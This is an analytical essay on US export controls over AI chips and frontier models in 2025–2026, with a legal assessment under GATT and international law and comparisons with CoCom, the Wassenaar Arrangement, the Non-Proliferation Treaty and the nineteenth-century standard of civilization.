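The Canadian government lost access to Mythos less than two weeks after Anthropic granted it in June, according to Rieger (2026), *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells its own models and stood to gain if customers became nervous about American ones. But Prime Minister Mark Carney also cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning against depending too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

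In Europe, some lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Their complaint was stronger than Poland's objection to its tier in 2025, because the cap on Poland never took effect, while companies in finance, health care and infrastructure lost Fable and Mythos overnight. Some Canadian commentators wanted middle powers to obtain guarantees of access to foreign models. A contract with Anthropic could not guarantee access, because the company has to obey an American export order even if it has promised a customer otherwise. Only an agreement with the US government could do so, but Lutnick had reserved the right to change his mind even towards American companies.

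### Lists that companies keep

Companies make most decisions about who may use their advanced models. Before the directive, Anthropic had given a small number of countries, companies and organisations access to Mythos, according to Rieger. Anthropic, not Washington, chose the recipients, including Canada. A government that Anthropic left out had no published test to meet and nobody to appeal to.

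Anthropic also sets the terms of use. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to misuse the model, and has acknowledged that this hurts it with customers. A foreign ministry that uses Fable under those terms leaves a 30-day record of its questions with an American company.

In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. According to Sobhan, it did so at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The government did not need an export order to keep most foreigners, and most Americans, from using the model.

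Companies also exclude whole countries. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It argued that the Chinese government could compel such firms to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. Like the diffusion rule, which considered a company's ultimate parent, Anthropic's test looks at ownership, but it is a condition of service, not a law. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company can look for another supplier, but it will have fewer options if the leading American developers adopt similar bans.

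The government's orders and Anthropic's own rules together had these effects on four kinds of user:

| User | From 12 June 2026 | From 26 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company not on the approved list | Neither model, because Anthropic had switched them off | Neither model | Fable 5; Mythos 5 if Anthropic agrees |
| Canadian employee of an approved American company | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Fable 5; Mythos 5 if Anthropic agrees |
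| Canadian government | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5; Mythos 5 if Anthropic agrees |
| Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Neither model | Neither model | Neither model, under Anthropic's ownership rule |

### The position in late 2026

The United States has since relied on voluntary review. An executive order Trump signed in June 2026 created a framework under which developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so allied governments cannot read the rules that may delay their access to new American models.

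The framework exempts open models and, by its own terms, does not restrict them after release. That may change, since Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

By the end of November, American companies were following different policies. OpenAI had released its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Some foreign institutions still receive early access. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Britain can therefore learn early what the model can do, but testing access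 does not allow British hospitals or banks to use it.

### China's draft controls

China is building a licensing system of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that most Chinese AI technology would remain freely exportable.

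The draft is closer to the diffusion rule's control on weights than to the June directive. A Brazilian bank could keep sending questions to a Chinese model over the internet, but a Chinese developer might need a licence to install a restricted model in the bank's own data centre. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

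A country that turns to China after an American refusal may therefore need Beijing's permission instead. The effect will depend on the final list and how officials apply it. China's draft already weakens the idea that only the United States wants to decide who may hold an advanced model, but it does not show that the American arrangements are fair.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, and neither the developer nor the developer's government can switch it off. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made this argument when he shared an industry letter in support of open models, which he said "enable sovereignty". SiliconANGLE lists Nvidia, IBM, Mozilla, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories. In a letter on its website, Microsoft (2026) describes open source as the basis on which American engineers and entrepreneurs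 built their "institutional sovereignty", and wants AI to offer Americans similar control. A downloaded copy does give its owner this control, though these companies also have commercial reasons to favour open models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to those who run them.

The main drawback of relying on open models is that they are less capable than the best closed ones. *Beyond the binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and remain some months behind the leading closed models. The gap can still be large on hard tasks. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo, a new American open-weight model, passed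 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent.

A delay of a few months hardly matters to an office that translates letters or summarises reports, but it matters much more to a government agency that protects networks, because attackers may already have something better. Axios noted that the June directive had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, and an open model would have restored only part of what they lost.

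The gap between open and closed models may also depend on access to the closed ones. Developers can improve a model by training it on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. SiliconANGLE reports strong suspicions that K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was trained this way on an industrial scale, though it found no evidence that K3 had learned from Mythos. If open models owe much of their progress to distillation, American companies that restrict their best models to a short list of users will also slow the development of the open models available to everyone else.

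Open weights do not free a country from chip controls either. Mistral, a French developer, released the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026. The model has about a trillion weights, which fill 1,000 gigabytes if each takes up one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5

A user therefore needs at least 13 of these chips to hold the model, and would probably buy two servers with eight chips each. That is a modest purchase for a university or ministry, but one in Brazil now needs American permission to make it. It can avoid this requirement by renting computing power from a company that already has the chips.

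## What international law and earlier technology controls permit

No treaty deals with AI chips or models. A judge ruling on the American controls would begin with a state's ordinary freedom to choose its trading partners, then ask whether the United States had agreed to limit that freedom.

### The right to refuse a sale

Many governments use their sovereign right to control what leaves their territory. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) notes that Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia also limit exports of advanced technology.

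The leading case on refusing to trade is the 1986 ruling by the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on American actions against Nicaragua. The United States had declared a general embargo on trade with Nicaragua on 1 May 1985. The court held that a state need not continue trading with another unless it has made a specific legal commitment to do so, and that the embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But the United States had made such a commitment in a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, and the court found by twelve votes to three that the embargo broke it.

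The law is less settled when a government refuses to sell in order to pressure another state. In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights. The UN Charter's ban on force is usually read as covering only armed force. Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, prefers a broader reading that includes economic coercion, and notes that the United States took a similar view during the oil embargo of 1973–74, but accepts that the question remains open.

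Even on the broad reading, refusing to sell H100s to a Brazilian company would probably not be coercion if the United States demanded nothing of Brazil. The warning in the November 2026 rule comes closer to coercion, because it threatens a country's unrelated exports if its government tolerates evasion of American controls.

### The trade-law ban on export restrictions

The most useful promise for a complaining government is in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's (WTO) main treaty on trade in goods. Article I requires a member that gives one country an advantage in its export rules to give all members the same advantage. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports except through duties, taxes or other charges, and it mentions export licences by name.

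The diffusion rule looks like a breach of both articles, since it capped chip exports to Poland but not to France. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) finds it a surprisingly close question whether the American controls on China breach them, partly because no panel has ever decided whether security-based export controls breach either article. The United States could argue that Article XI bans only licences that share out a quota, but a panel held in 1999 that India restricted imports merely by requiring licences that officials could refuse at their discretion. In 1988, another panel objected to Japan taking up to three months to issue export licences for chips.

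The American argument would not have justified the diffusion rule's country caps, which were plainly quotas. It would better support the November 2026 rule, because that rule requires licences without setting a national quota.

Trade law offers less protection to a customer who loses access to a model. Using a model over the internet is more like buying a service than a good, and the WTO's agreement on services mainly protects foreign suppliers. The Canadian government was a customer when it lost access to Mythos in June 2026.

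### The security exception

GATT Article XXI(b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", as long as the action falls into one of three categories:

1. It relates to nuclear materials.
2. It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
3. The member takes it in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

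Governments soon tested the GATT's security exception. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States controlled exports of scarce or militarily useful goods to Eastern Europe while licensing them for Western European countries in the Marshall Plan. It warned that almost anything could count as part of a country's "war potential". The other GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one, with three abstentions. As Jaffe shows, they never decided whether the controls would have breached Article I without the exception.

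Seventy years later a WTO panel set out how far such a claim is open to review. Russia had restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had no power to examine its security claim, and the United States agreed that the claim was beyond review. The panel's report, WTO's *Russia* (2019), rejected this position and divided the decision between the state and the panel:

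| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does the action fall into one of the three categories? | The panel, on the facts |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, if it acts in good faith |
| Could the action plausibly protect those interests? | The panel, which applies a low standard |
| Is the action necessary? | The state |

The panel found support in the drafting history. In 1947, members of the American delegation disagreed about whether each country should be the sole judge of its own security claims. Those who feared that other countries would abuse that power won the vote.

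Russia still won the case, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions had a plausible connection to it. Ukraine showed that Russia had imposed some of the restrictions in direct response to Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union, but the panel considered this only a partial explanation. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, try to separate the security interests in the case from the economic ones, which the panel did not require Russia to do. A commercial motive therefore does not by itself defeat a security claim, although the panel said a state may not simply relabel trade interests as security interests.

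The United States has done badly under this approach. In December 2022 panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium and its requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China", because it had not shown that an emergency existed. Jaffe thinks it would have a better chance of defending chip controls as limits on goods that supply a military establishment. Under one scholar's proposed test, which Jaffe finds persuasive, whether goods fall into that category depends on how likely they are to reach a military, how sensitive they are, and whether military tension exists. Reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips would help the United States on the first point.

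Jaffe's analysis concerns China, and the defence would be harder to make for restrictions on Poland or Brazil. The United States would have to argue that chips sold there might reach a Chinese military user. The word "indirectly" leaves room for this argument, and smuggling through other countries is a real problem. But smuggling would not fully explain why the diffusion rule kept even approved Tier 2 companies about a year behind the leaders. The panel in the Russian case described essential security as protecting a state's territory and people and keeping order at home. A technological lead over friendly countries does not obviously fit that description.

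No panel is likely to settle these questions soon. China complained about the chip controls in December 2022 and has expanded its complaint since, but the case has not reached a panel. The US trade representative's office lists it as pending in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. A losing government can also block a panel's ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings in this way. Brazil could bring a case against the chip licences, but it could not count on a binding result.

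### Chips made outside the United States

A state's right to control exports covers goods that leave its own territory. When a Taiwanese factory sells a chip to a Brazilian company, the chip may never enter the United States, so American jurisdiction over the sale needs another basis. A state may regulate its own nationals abroad and, within disputed limits, foreign conduct that threatens its security or has serious effects on its territory. A foreign factory's use of American tools is not clearly a sufficient basis for jurisdiction under international law.

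European governments rejected a similar claim in 1982. The Reagan administration tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by extending its export controls to equipment that foreign companies made with American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology do not have a nationality that lets a government control them abroad. Britain ordered several companies to ignore the controls, and a Dutch court ordered an American company's subsidiary to deliver equipment it had sold for the project. The United States lifted the controls that November.

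China made much the same objection in its WTO complaint, arguing that the chip rules force other members to apply American policy. Jaffe leaves the legality of the rules' reach abroad to further research.

The best American defence is that the United States enforces the rule mainly by controlling its own exports. A Taiwanese factory that disobeys may lose its supply of American software and machines, but American officials do not seize chips in Taiwan. Each refusal to supply the factory may be lawful, yet together the refusals can make a Taiwanese company follow an American rule on a sale that Taiwan's government allows. Several allied governments now cooperate with the controls, which makes a protest like that of 1982 less likely. Their cooperation is not consent from Brazil, so the claim over foreign-made chips has a weaker legal basis than the control of exports from American territory.

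### Sovereign equality and the right to development

In the essay for Völkerrechtsblog, Shivam Kumar argues against the tiers on broader principles than trade law. Kumar argues that the United States violated sovereign equality by assigning most of the world's people to Tier 2 without negotiating with their governments. Kumar also appeals to the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. Kumar reasons that if equal states are entitled to plan their own economic futures, one of them should not be able to ration the computing power that modern economies depend on. Kumar concludes that an executive order could in effect cancel the right to development.

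No international court has held that states' legal equality gives them a right to another state's goods. The Nicaragua judgment suggests the opposite, since it held that a state may stop trading with another unless it has promised otherwise. Brazil, which mines most of the world's niobium, could likewise refuse to sell the metal to American steelmakers, subject to the same GATT articles.

Sovereign equality protects a government's freedom to choose its own policies, so it supports a stronger objection to conditions on access than to refusals of access. Kumar mentions the assurances that could double a Tier 2 country's cap, but bases the legal argument on the ranking of countries.

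The right to development is weaker still as a legal claim against the United States. The 1986 declaration is not a treaty, and the United States cast the only vote against it, with 146 in favor and eight abstentions. African states made the right binding among themselves in their regional human rights charter, but the United States is not a party to it. The declaration calls on states to cooperate in development but does not specify what they must sell.

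Kumar's claim also overstates what the diffusion rule would have done to Tier 2 countries, whose caps left room for all but the most advanced models. The complaint is much stronger for Haiti, a Tier 3 country that urgently needs development. But even if the policy was unfair, to find it unlawful a court would still need a legal rule that forbids it.

### Three earlier systems of control

Governments sorted countries for access to technology long before AI chips existed. Three of these arrangements covered goods that could strengthen a foreign military, so they were closer in purpose to the chip controls than the standard of civilization was.

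| | CoCom, 1949–94 | Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the classes? | The United States and its allies, by unanimous agreement | Members choose new members by consensus; each decides for itself which buyers to refuse | The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted |
| Did the lower class consent? | No | Non-members did not | Yes, by joining |
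| What did it receive? | Embargoed states received nothing | Non-members can read the control lists | Access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks |
| How could a state change class? | The allies had to agree to relax their controls | It can apply, but any member can block it | It cannot become a recognised nuclear-weapon state |

#### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, had no founding treaty. Its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and, later, China. Most members belonged to NATO, and Japan joined CoCom in 1952. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed the others' agreement. The United States could not write the lists alone, but it had considerable leverage because, under a 1951 law, countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet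 bloc could lose American aid.

The allies eased export controls on an embargoed state when they changed their minds about it. They relaxed the controls on China in the 1980s because it had become a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union, although it was still under Communist rule. They removed Hungary from the list in 1992, after it had held free elections and introduced its own export controls.

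CoCom's controls targeted military rivals, so they are a good precedent for Tier 3, which also included such rivals. For Tier 2, a closer parallel is how the United States treated countries outside both blocs. Under a 1985 amendment to American law, a neutral country that adopted controls comparable to CoCom's could receive the licensing benefits of a member.

In the 1980s India sought a powerful Cray supercomputer, but the United States offered a weaker one for weather forecasting, with safeguards against other uses. India bought it but also set up a state centre to design its own machines, the first of which was ready in 1991. This supports the argument of several critics of the diffusion rule that limits on friendly buyers encourage them to look for other suppliers or become suppliers themselves.

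#### The Wassenaar Arrangement

After CoCom closed in 1994, 33 states, including Russia, created the Wassenaar Arrangement to coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members agree on common lists of controlled items and tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but each makes its own licensing decisions. A new member needs effective export controls and the consent of all existing members. India joined in 2017, but China is not a member.

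Kumar considers Wassenaar an improvement on CoCom because it brought in more states, published its lists and provided for regular review. However, its consensus rule also made it easier to obstruct. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Russia has in effect blocked new controls on emerging technologies since 2022. The United States has turned to its own controls and to agreements with smaller groups of allies. China claimed in its WTO complaint that the American control list covers 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international regimes.

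Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement did not determine a country's tier under the diffusion rule. India, Poland and Switzerland were members but were in Tier 2, while Taiwan was in Tier 1 without being a member. This counts against defending the tiers as a simple extension of the multilateral system. The November 2026 list fits that system somewhat better, since none of its five countries is a member.

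In 1995, while Wassenaar was taking shape, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers, with performance limits that rose as ordinary computers became faster. In 1999 it moved Brazil, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic from the second tier to the first. The three European countries had just joined NATO, and Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the year before. In 2001 the administration merged the first and second tiers. The computer export tiers resemble the diffusion rule more closely than any of the three international arrangements does, and they show that a country need not stay in a middle tier permanently. Washington still decided which countries to promote, as it did in 2025.

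#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has two classes of member. Nuclear-weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections to verify that they are keeping that promise.

In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty gain a recognised right to civilian nuclear energy and a commitment from all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that this commitment includes a duty to conclude the negotiations. The nuclear powers have not done so, and critics reasonably say that they have not kept their side of the bargain. Non-nuclear states can at least cite that bargain,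 whereas the diffusion rule placed no matching duty on the United States.

Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, which had the industry to build a bomb. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so the treaty's limits do not bind them. A country could not avoid the US AI diffusion rule by withdrawing or refusing to join, because the rule controlled what sellers could supply to it.

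India's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited its access to nuclear trade. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which from 1992 generally refused nuclear trade with countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. Indian officials called the system "nuclear apartheid". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, used the phrase in the title of a 1998 article in *Foreign Affairs*, published a few months after India tested weapons again. He asked why nuclear weapons should give security to five countries but be dangerous in Indian hands.

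The racial comparison is weak, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear power but not most European states. Singh's objection to a permanent privilege is much stronger. A state cannot change whether it tested a bomb before 1967, and when the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear members gave up the chance to make its renewal depend on disarmament. But a fixed date has one advantage over the standard of civilization, because the nuclear powers cannot keep adding requirements for a state that hopes to qualify.

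In September 2008, under strong American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export ban. India had agreed to separate its civilian and military nuclear programmes, open the civilian one to inspection, maintain its pause on nuclear testing and bring its export controls into line with the group's. India kept its weapons and gained access to foreign reactors and uranium, but it is still not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

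India's record of not spreading nuclear technology helped its case, as did its large market for reactors and the American wish for a partner against China. Pakistan asked Washington for a similar arrangement and did not get one. Its record was far worse, since the head of its enrichment programme had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group had also set no general test that Pakistan could try to meet.

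## Testing the comparison point by point

Consular courts had a basis in treaty law but still rested on a ranking of peoples, so the legality of the American chip controls does not show whether they repeat the standard of civilization. The table compares the controls with that standard on eight points. It has separate columns for the diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced, and the controls of late 2026, which are in force but rank countries less openly.

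| Question | Standard of civilization | AI diffusion rule | Controls in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the criteria? | The Western powers, each for itself | One government | One government |
| Did they publish them? | No official list | Detailed conditions for companies, two general tests for countries | A stated diversion risk for five countries; Gulf terms mostly unpublished |
| What did the criteria measure? | Government, law and customs | Handling of chips, ownership, shared interests with the United States | Diversion risk, ownership, value as a partner or market |
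| What did a low rank cost? | Authority over foreigners and tariffs; for the lowest, territory | Chips and model weights beyond set amounts | Chips without a licence |
| Who judged? | The powers that held the privileges | BIS and other departments | The Commerce Secretary and other officials |
| How could a state rise? | Reform and bargaining | Assurances could double its cap; it could not apply for Tier 1 | Bargaining |
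| Could it fall again? | Rarely, once its treaties were equal | Yes, if BIS amended the regulation | Yes, and five countries did |
| Did the ranking states bind themselves? | Not to the standard | They bound companies, not the government | The same |

### Findings on the eight points

In both systems, outsiders wrote requirements for countries that had no part in drafting them. The American system concentrates the decision in one government. Japan had to satisfy every treaty power, but it could begin with whichever was readiest to negotiate, as it did with Britain in 1894. Brazil has to persuade only the United States, which is simpler, but it has no other government to turn to if the United States refuses.

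The American controls compare most favourably with the standard of civilization in how they publish their requirements. No Japanese minister in 1880 could have looked up which requirements his country still had to meet. A Malaysian data-centre company in 2025 could read all 19 conditions for approval, but its government had only two general tests for admission to Tier 1. BIS therefore improved on the old practice a great deal for companies but only slightly for states.

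The two systems also measured different things. Gong's list covers a state's institutions and customs, whereas BIS mostly asked where the chips would go, who owned the company and how well it secured its facilities. No country had to change its marriage law or form of government to obtain more chips. The human-rights conditions are closest to the old requirements, but they applied to approved companies and the use of their chips. The Tier 1 test may be an exception, because officials could have counted a country's political habits as part of its "ecosystem".

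An essay in From the New World that argues against the diffusion rule recommends investing in the Global South's digital infrastructure, partly because "the norms of their society evolve alongside their technology". This idea of changing other societies is closer to the nineteenth-century faith in the civilising effects of trade than anything in the rule is.

A state with a low rank once lost part of its authority at home, whereas a Tier 2 country would have lost access to something that others made. That loss could still have been serious. Harithas calculates that the cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, and perhaps 6,400 of the chips likely to be on sale in 2027. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from an Indian defence institute, found that most Tier 2 countries did not yet need as much computing power as the rule allowed.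 Harithas answers that forbidding a country to try is quite different from telling it that it would never have won. The complaint is fair, but it concerns a lost opportunity, which is a different kind of injury from a country losing its courts.

The two cases are most alike in that the judge had a stake in the outcome. The governments that reviewed Chinese justice in 1926 stood to lose privileges if China passed. The Commerce Department decides who may buy American chips while also promoting American AI exports and protecting an American lead. In the essay for Völkerrechtsblog, Shivam Kumar adds that the comment period on the diffusion rule gave foreign governments no meaningful way to contest the rule's basic premises. The older procedure was better in one respect, because the 1926 commission inspected Chinese courts and published its reasons, while BIS published no such report on Poland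 in 2025 or Brazil in 2026.

States have risen under the American controls mainly by bargaining, and the United Arab Emirates is the clearest case. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the country from group D:4 in the export regulations to the more favoured group A:5. But BIS kept the D:4 licence requirement for advanced chips, except for approved recipients. These include Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, and the AI companies G42 and Core42, whose approval was to lapse after 270 days. As of August 2026, BIS adds other recipients if the Secretary of Commerce approves them after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

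The Ottoman Empire had a similar experience in 1856, when the powers admitted it to the public law of Europe but kept their consular courts there. Otherwise the Emirati case counts against the comparison. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies, and it offered safeguards and investment, not political reform. China's partial rise in January 2026 had even less to do with reform. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the change as securing the benefits of American leadership in AI. Bargaining power therefore mattered in both systems, but domestic reform mattered much less in the American one.

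A state can also lose its standing more easily now. Jurists sometimes demoted states in their writings, as Lawrence did with China in 1901, but no power brought its consular courts back to Japan after 1899. Japan's position depended on treaties, while a country's position under the chip controls depends on a regulation. Brazil, which needed no licence before 2025, now needs one. Tier 1 status was not much safer, since Canada lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

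The United States imposed stricter conditions on its companies than on its own government. An American company that wanted universal approval would have had to meet the same security and human-rights conditions as a foreign one. American government agencies faced no such conditions at home, and no foreign inspector could have checked an American data centre. The Western powers likewise did not apply the standard of civilization to themselves. But full members of the family of nations owed one another duties under treaties and custom, while a Tier 1 country had only a permission that the United States could withdraw.

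### The Tier 1 list as evidence

Officials may not apply the test they state, so the list of countries is a useful check. Of the 18 partners in Tier 1, 15 were European countries or settler states (Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The others were Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. None was in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Yet BIS put Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and Switzerland in Tier 2, along with Israel. A cultural test is unlikely to explain why Spain was in Tier 1 and Portugal was not.

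A mostly Western list does not by itself show a cultural motive, because other explanations also predict a mostly Western list. Harithas sees three kinds of country in Tier 1: close Western or NATO allies, leading chip producers, and members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. MP-IDSA also mentions trustworthy export controls. One can test each explanation by counting its misfits, meaning the countries that BIS put in Tier 1 but the explanation does not predict, and those that it predicts but BIS left out.

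| Explanation and measure | In Tier 1 but not predicted | Predicted but left out | Misfits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western culture: the EU, the European Free Trade Association, Britain and the three settler states | 3: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 20, including Austria, Greece, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland | 23 |
| Treaty alliance: NATO, or an American defence treaty in Asia or the Pacific | 2: Ireland, Taiwan | 21: 19 NATO members, the Philippines and Thailand | 23 |
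| Export-control membership: the Wassenaar Arrangement, except Russia | 1: Taiwan | 23, including India, Mexico, Poland and South Africa | 24 |
| Chip supply chain: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Malaysia and Singapore | 14 | 3: Israel, Malaysia, Singapore | 17 |
| Cold War export controls: CoCom in its last years | 6: Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan | 4: Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal, Turkey | 10 |

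These totals depend partly on the measures. The alliance count includes New Zealand, although the United States suspended its defence obligations to it in 1986. It leaves out the Latin American members of the 1947 Rio Treaty, which would add many more countries that do not fit the pattern. The supply-chain measure is the roughest. German lenses and Belgian research also matter to chipmaking, but even a generous count would not explain the tier given to New Zealand or Norway.

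Most of these explanations do badly, since a theory that predicted no partners would have 18 misfits. Alliance and Wassenaar membership fail mainly because they cover too many countries. Sixteen of the 18 partners had a defence treaty with the United States and 17 belonged to Wassenaar, so each was nearly necessary for Tier 1, but neither was close to sufficient. Western culture has about as many misfits as alliance does, and it misses all three Asian partners.

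CoCom's membership matches the list best. Several of the partners outside CoCom, including Finland and Sweden, had cooperated with its controls, while CoCom had withheld technology from Poland. There is no evidence that American officials copied the old membership, but long experience of policing exports and sharing intelligence together may explain the list better than culture alone. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, since CoCom was itself largely Western. A test based on old habits of trust would also be hard for Poland to pass, because it cannot change which side of the Cold War it was on.

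BIS gave diversion risk as one of its reasons but published no ratings of countries, so no one can count how many placements don't fit it. Harithas suspects that officials unofficially kept allies out of Tier 1 if their export enforcement seemed too weak, and reports that officials had flagged countries in Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe as diversion risks. This could explain Malaysia and perhaps Poland. It explains Portugal and Austria less well, because they apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports as France, although each country enforces it separately. Taiwan's place in Tier 1 also fits poorly, because in October 2024, three months before BIS put it there, researchers found a chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor.

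BIS gave diversion as its reason for adding five countries in the November 2026 rule, and Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and Switzerland were not among them. This makes it less likely that diversion explains all of Tier 2. It does not prove what officials believed in January 2025, because a different administration chose the countries to add almost two years later.

A Carnegie Endowment article (2025) defended some form of country tiers but recommended better treatment for India, Israel and Poland. It also advised the United States to use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". This advice treats a country's strategic value as a reason to give it chips, whatever its culture. The later Gulf agreements fit it well.

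### Consular courts and American control of chips abroad

If a Brazilian company in São Paulo sells a server with eight H100s to another Brazilian company across the street, the sale needs American permission even though the server never leaves Brazil. This is because the licence requirement of November 2026 covers transfers within the five listed countries as well as shipments to them, as Morrison Foerster explains. Cremean (2026), a legal study of these powers, describes the foreign direct product rule as further expanding American controls in foreign countries.

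American jurisdiction over exported chips resembles consular jurisdiction in that one state's law governs a transaction on another state's soil, but it attaches to the chip rather than to a person. A British merchant in a Chinese port remained under British law whatever he bought or sold, whereas American law applies to whoever holds the chip. Morrison Foerster notes that the new control on data centres with Chinese customers can apply even if the current holder took no part in the original export.

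The local state also loses less. A Chinese magistrate could not try the British merchant, while Brazilian courts keep full authority over both companies. If the seller ignores the American rule, a Brazilian judge can still enforce the contract. American officials can put the seller on the Entity List and cut off its supplies, but they cannot hold court in Brazil. Brazil could order the seller to complete the sale, much as Britain told companies in 1982 to ignore American controls on pipeline equipment. China could not lawfully overrule a consular court without the other government's consent.

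The older system had a stronger basis in consent, at least formally. China signed treaties that allowed consular courts, though often under threat. Brazil has signed no treaty that gives the United States authority over chips already in the country. A Brazilian buyer may have accepted American conditions in its contract, but a company cannot consent on behalf of the state.

The contrast between persons and goods is also imperfect. The location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent can determine whether it needs a licence, and the June 2026 directive applied to individuals according to their citizenship. The exemption for American-owned data centres in Brazil is a milder version of the legal advantage that foreigners had over local competitors in treaty ports.

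Fidler describes how such privileges led local merchants to press their governments for Western-style commercial laws so that they could compete with the foreigners. Chinese merchants succeeded. Brazilian data-centre companies now have a similar reason to ask their government for export controls that would satisfy Washington. If Brazil adopts them, it will have changed its law under pressure from the American rule, but its courts will keep all their authority.

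### Writers on hierarchy and digital colonialism

Several critics describe the tiers as a hierarchy, but none of those discussed here compares them with the standard of civilization. Kumar comes nearest, in an essay for Völkerrechtsblog that calls the tiers a "constructed hierarchy" and finds that they follow existing alignment with the United States uncomfortably closely, but the essay draws its historical parallel with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Harithas compares American policy with an empire to make the practical point that an empire's benefits must always seem within reach, or the people outside will resent it.

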